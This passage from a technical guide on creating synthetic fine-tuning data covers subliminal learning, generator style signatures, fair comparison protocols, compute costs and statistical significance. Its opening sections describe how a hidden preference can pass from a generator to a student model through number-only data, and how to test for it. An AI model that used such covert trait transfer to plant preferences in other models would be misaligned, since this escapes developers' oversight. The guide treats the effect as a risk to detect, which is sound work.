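Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a generator to love a certain animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only responses that consisted of correctly formatted numbers. A student trained on these responses sometimes became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although the data contained only numbers. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared for some animals in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

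Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined when this happens in open-weight models. The weights that LoRA adds to the original W₀ are a product of two small matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r limits how complex the change can be. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 10,000 lists of numbers per data set, then asked 50 questions about animals, 100 times each. The table shows how often its answers mentioned wolves when the generator of the lists had been told to love wolves. The original rate was 8.9%. Training used Qwen's default system prompt for all three rows.

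| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The preference passed to the student most strongly at medium ranks and mostly disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. It also disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and was absent in Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile.

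Greedy decoding didn't stop the generator from passing its preference to the student. A preference for cats transferred best through greedy data, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. One suggested explanation is that the best temperature depends on how confident the generator is about the few digits that carry the signal. A separate study by Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect vanished when training skipped the tokens on which the generator and student would make different predictions.

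Subliminal learning is thus a smaller worry for a project that updates all the student's weights. A project that uses LoRA should test the student with the system prompt from training and with others, since a test with only one prompt could miss the trait. It's unclear whether the finding applies to the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Filtering the text more strictly is unlikely to help when the text is only numbers.

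#### The generator's writing habits

Ordinary style passes to a student much more reliably. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use only a student's answers to identify which model wrote its training data. Their method replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags. These sequences capture habits such as Llama 3.3's "Step 1" headings and Qwen3's frequent use of "let me". One older Llama model wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 mathematics answers.

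To find out whether decoding settings caused the similarity, Jang and colleagues generated new training data from three models with identical settings, including a temperature of 0.7. They trained 19 students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each on one generator's responses. For each student, they measured how much closer its style had moved to each candidate model, Δ_k. They then compared the movement towards the true generator T with the average for the others:

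$$I_T=\Delta_T-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq T}\Delta_k$$

Each of the 19 students moved most towards its own generator. The average I_T was 0.163, compared with 0.167 when each generator used its default settings, so making the settings equal hardly weakened the signature. In a separate test, varying one generator's temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 shifted the measure of the signature by 0.014 on average, while changing the generator shifted it by 0.193.

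The signature also survived later training. The method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source for 12 public models that other developers had trained further, mostly with reinforcement learning. However, later SFT on another model's responses can hide the earlier source, and closely related generators are much harder to tell apart.

So a different temperature won't remove a generator's habits, and neither will best-of-N if every candidate shares them. Removing formatting isn't enough either, since Llama's step headings were still recognisable from their wording after the researchers stripped out the markup. To avoid a habit, a project can choose another generator, tell the generator to avoid it, or have a program reject responses that contain it. The last two work only for habits that someone has noticed, so it helps to read a few dozen of the generator's responses side by side before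 producing thousands.

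## Running a fair comparison on your own task

Published experiments differ in their students, prompts, scorers and judges, so they are a weak guide to what will work on your task. You can get better evidence by training copies of one student on different versions of the same data set that differ only in the choice of response.

### The protocol

1. Fix the training prompts, the starting checkpoint and the training settings. Set aside test prompts that no one uses for tuning.
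2. For every training prompt, generate one greedy response and a pool of 16 samples from the same generator.
3. Run the search or revision procedure on the same prompts, with the same generator and final scorer.
4. Build five data sets with one response per prompt: the greedy response, the highest-scoring sample, the searched response, a random sample from the pool and the longest sample from the pool.
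5. Train a fresh copy of the student on each data set, for the same number of response tokens.
6. Test every student with the same decoding method, prompt template and judge. The judge should be independent of the scorer, such as a person or a model from another family.

The random sample is needed because best-of-16 differs from greedy decoding in both temperature and selection. Comparing the greedy and random students shows the effect of temperature, and comparing the random and best-of-16 students shows the effect of selection. With a pass/fail scorer, training on a random choice among the passing samples also shows whether ranking them helps.

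Selection methods often fail to beat a random choice. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and found that a subset chosen for the structure of its reasoning worked no better than a random subset of the same size. In *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), choosing training items at random worked at least as well as choosing them by difficulty.

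In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing among responses to mathematics and physics questions. They sampled at temperature 1.2 and kept the correct answers. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 or 0.001 did not consistently improve results, and neither did picking the most varied correct answers.

Training a student on the longest sample controls for length. If that student does as well as the best-of-16 student, the scorer may be selecting for little more than length.

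Selected responses are often longer, so 10,000 of them can contain more training text than 10,000 greedy ones. Stopping every run after the same number of response tokens, with the prompts in random order, equalizes the amount of text but leaves out a few prompts. *Follow the Features* (2026), a study of data selection, fixed every sequence at 256 tokens so that no method could gain from longer examples. Cutting responses off is risky for instruction following, because a student can't learn to write exactly three bullet points from a response that was cut off after two.

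The data sets should also cover the same prompts. If none of the 16 lift notes for a prompt passes, dropping that prompt from only the best-of-16 data makes that data set easier than the others. Even a filter that removes little data can affect results. In *zip2zip++* (2026), which describes a way to shorten the token sequences a model processes, a filter discarded about 6.5% of the training text, and training without it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 8.2 points.

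Test conditions can also change scores. *zip2zip++* reports that re-running some models on a later date changed their GSM8K scores by 1.3 to 1.7 points because their prompt template included the current date. The decoding method can have a larger effect. In the translation experiments, switching the students from beam search to sampling changed their scores more than the choice of scorer did.

### What each source costs

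Suppose a project has 10,000 prompts and an average response of 500 tokens. Greedy decoding generates 5 million tokens and best-of-16 generates 80 million. A revision search with 15 revisions per prompt, each followed by a 200-token judgement, generates 15 × (500 + 200) × 10,000 = 105 million tokens in addition to the first drafts.

Generating tokens is only part of the compute, because scorers also have to process the responses. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) estimates that a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token when running and 6P when training. The last column below uses these figures to compare total compute, including two passes of SFT.

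| Source | Tokens generated | Scoring | Tokens processed as input | Total compute (greedy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 million | None | – | 1 |
| Best of 16 | 80 million | 160,000 scores | 80 million | 5 |
| MBR over 16 | 80 million | 2.4 million pairwise judgements | 2,400 million | 72 |
| First draft and 15 revisions | 110 million | 150,000 judgements | 180 million | 9 |

(This assumes that all the models are the same size, ignores the prompts, and gives no credit for reusing earlier computation. The MBR judge outputs only a grade. If it wrote 200 tokens of explanation each time, it would generate another 480 million tokens.)

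Best-of-16 generates 16 times as many tokens as greedy decoding but takes about five times the total compute, because training takes the same amount for both. Almost all of MBR's compute goes to the judge. A judge one-tenth the size of the generator would reduce MBR's total from 72 to 10. The random and longest samples come from the existing pool, so each of these controls needs only an extra training run.

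The table also shows that the compute search uses for 15 revisions is enough for best-of-29, so comparing it with best-of-16 favours search. The comparison should also count rejected text. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of training data for agents, counts the cost of discarded generations separately from the tokens kept for SFT.

Stopping early can save much of this. Sampling lift notes until one passes takes 3.3 draws on average and generates about 17 million tokens instead of 80 million. If a revision search stops after four revisions on average, close to the figure in SPAR, it generates 28 million tokens instead of 105 million.

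You can use a reward model to score unfinished responses and stop generating the worst ones, even though it has no pass mark. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 1,000 responses to one prompt, scored after 256 tokens. Stopping every response whose partial score was below that of the eventual winner would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. This figure is idealised because no one knows the winner's partial score in advance.

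The practical method drops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring responses whenever the GPU is about to run out of memory. Ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach a similar reward in a similar time. The saving is smaller when N is modest. With 16 responses of 500 tokens each, stopping the worse half after 250 tokens reduces generation from 8,000 tokens to 6,000.

### Equal compute with a cheaper generator

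A smaller generator can write more responses for the same compute. If the responses are equally long, the number of samples per prompt S that each model can afford is inversely proportional to its size P:

$$S_{\text{small}}=\frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\,S_{\text{large}}$$

Suppose a 27-billion-parameter model passes the lift-note check 50% of the time and a 9-billion-parameter model passes 30% of the time. With the compute the larger model uses for one sample, the smaller model can write three, and at least one of them passes 66% of the time. The smaller model loses this advantage at 10 samples against 30, because both models almost always produce at least one passing note. Without a check, the smaller model's extra samples don't help, because only 30% of its notes are right.

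Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested this on competition mathematics with Gemma 2 models of these two sizes. They kept solutions with correct answers and trained three students by SFT. At equal compute, the smaller generator's data produced better students in every case, with relative gains of 2% to 6%. The larger generator's data was better when both models wrote one solution per problem, so the result depended on what was held equal.

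The smaller model did better mainly because its extra attempts solved more of the problems. Its correct answers came from faulty reasoning about 7 percentage points more often, but this did not make the trained students' reasoning worse. When Bansal and colleagues removed the known answers and either skipped the check or used a language model as judge, the larger Gemma model's data was slightly better.

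They also ran a test on instruction following. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote one response to each of 5,000 instructions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 35 to each, which cost the same at August 2024 prices. Students trained on Flash's responses scored higher on IFEval than those trained on Pro's, with a relative gain of 12.8% for the 9-billion-parameter student. But prices are an unreliable measure of compute, and because Flash supplied 35 different responses per instruction, the result doesn't show that a cheaper model is a better source when each prompt gets one response.

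Later studies don't settle the question, because many compare equal numbers of responses instead of equal compute. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 student on 32 correct answers per mathematics question. The student scored 42.4% when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and 33.8% when Qwen2.5-72B did. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), changing the generator's size affected a word-overlap score more than any filter did.

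Other results favour cheaper generators:

- *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that the strongest generator isn't always the best source, even among correct answers.
- In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), a smaller generator from the student's own model family was more effective than stronger ones from outside it, and used 63% to 77% less compute.
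- *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) used smaller models only for the worse response in each preference pair. This cut the cost of those responses by a factor of 2 to 108. It also raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score by 3.1 points on code and 1.9 on mathematics, compared with using the student's own rejected responses.

The compute saved by using a more efficient generator is usually better used for new prompts than for more responses to existing ones. Guo and colleagues found that at large budgets, new questions helped more than further responses to old ones. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, training on every correct solution worked better than keeping one per problem. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), however, keeping one random correct response per prompt reduced the data from 57,380 examples to 8,739, and four of the five students stayed within 1.3 points of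 their original scores. The fifth, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, fell from 23.2% to 18.0%.

### How large a difference has to be

If a student passes a share p of n independent test prompts, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{541}}\approx 0.018$$

for a score of 78% on IFEval's 541 prompts. The score would therefore typically vary by about 1.8 points between equally good sets of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing this figure next to every score.

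Suppose the greedy student scores 78% and the best-of-16 student scores 80%. If they had answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so a 2-point lead from one run each would be weak evidence.

They answered the same prompts, however, so the comparison can ignore prompts that both passed or both failed. If only the best-of-16 student passes b prompts and only the greedy student passes c, the standard error of the difference is

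$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A 2-point lead is about 11 prompts. The table shows how much the p-value for that lead depends on the number of disagreements. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either student.

| Only best-of-16 passes | Only greedy passes | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 0.8 points | 0.03 |
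| 56 | 45 | 1.9 points | 0.32 |

The bottom row is more realistic. In *zip2zip++*, two runs of the same training recipe disagreed on 240 of 1,319 mathematics problems (18%), and their scores differed by 1.8 points. The same rate of disagreement on IFEval would be 98 prompts.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares many pairs of models and offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error is about equal to the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, a difference between two students on IFEval would have to reach about 3.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

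Sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores reduces the noise further, because much of it comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that a difference must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, so averaging requires testing the students with sampling, which is a good choice only if users will also get sampled answers.

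These formulas need enough independent prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual standard error is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred prompts. Ten versions of the lift request also give less information than ten unrelated requests, since a student that fails one will probably fail others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for such groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error.

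#### Repeating the training

Pairing and averaging measure the difference between two particular students. They don't show whether training again with the same method would give the same result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe.

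If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference Δ is roughly

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation across runs (σ) was mostly below 1 point. With σ = 1, you need 6 runs per method for a 90% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the 5% significance level. With Kirouane and Petrocheilos's σ of 4.4, you need 102.

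Few projects will train 12 students for one comparison, but three runs per method are a reasonable minimum. With σ = 1, three runs reduce training's contribution to the standard error from 1.4 points to 0.8, and they show whether σ is much larger than expected. Each run should use freshly sampled candidates as well as a new seed, because the quality of the sampled candidates also varies. *Large-Scale Data Selection* similarly drew new data for each of the three runs of its random baseline.

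The report should list every run's score, since an average can hide failures. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), most runs of a small classifier scored about 0.97, but about one in five scored much lower, several of them close to chance, so almost none were near the average.

### Training, or selecting at run time

Best-of-16 can also choose the answers that users see, without any SFT. Each request then requires generating 15 extra responses and scoring all 16. Under the cost table's assumptions, after about 12,000 requests this extra work has cost as much as generating, scoring and training on best-of-16 data. Training is cheaper beyond that point, though repeated runs and controls raise the number of requests needed to break even.

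However, the trained student may not match the quality of selecting answers at run time. In the experiments described earlier, students trained on selected responses often recovered only a small part of the gain from run-time selection. It is therefore useful to add the starting model with best-of-16 at run time as a sixth entry in the comparison. This entry requires a scorer that works on new requests, which rules out checks against a known answer.

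Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compare the two options mathematically in a simplified setting. The first is SFT on n correct responses. The second is to train a reward model on n scored responses from an unchanged generator, then use it to choose among N responses at run time. Each response is a string of T bits with a reward of 1 or 0, which can depend on the whole string or, as in a mathematics problem, on the final answer alone. They assume that the generator has at least a fixed chance α of answering any prompt correctly.

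The table gives their results for a reward that depends only on the last bit.

| Situation | SFT | Selecting at run time |
|---|---|---|
| The student can represent the target exactly, and each prompt has one fixed correct response | Error is at most about log(T)/n | Error can grow in proportion to T |
| The student can't represent the target exactly | Reward can stay at 0 with any amount of data | Reward approaches 1 if the reward model can be accurate enough |
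| The student can represent the target, but the training responses vary | Can need a number of examples proportional to T | The number of examples needed doesn't depend on T, for a finite set of possible models |

SFT can fail in the middle row because it doesn't prepare the student to continue from its own mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues recommend SFT when the student can learn the task exactly, especially for long responses, and run-time selection otherwise.

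The bottom row is the closest to ordinary instruction data, since sampled responses to the same kind of request vary. But the SFT failures come from examples constructed to show that failure is possible, so they don't predict how often it happens. The analysis also assumes that SFT trains on perfect responses from a separate source, instead of winning responses from the same generator. It therefore gives a reason to test both options but little evidence about which will perform better.

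### Choosing a starting point

The eight-sample pilot described earlier gives the pass rate. The thresholds below are rough and partly a matter of judgement.

| Scorer | Success rate in the pilot | Budget | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable program | Over 90% | Any | One passing response per prompt, and harder prompts |
| Reliable program | 10–90% | Small | Sampling until one passes, with a limit of 8 |
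| Reliable program | 10–90% | Large | A limit of 16, then more prompts or DPO pairs |
| Reliable program | Under 10% | Small | A stronger generator or a clearer prompt |
| Reliable program | Under 10% | Large | Revising failed drafts, tested against sampling at equal compute |
| Reward model or judge | Most responses acceptable | Small | Best of 4, with a check on length |
| Reward model or judge | Most responses acceptable | Large | Best of 8 to 16, or MBR with a small judge, after people have read the top-scoring responses |
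| Any that works on new requests | Best of N clearly beats the trained student | Fewer than about 12,000 requests | Selecting at run time |
| None that beats a random choice | Any | Any | One response per prompt from a stronger generator |
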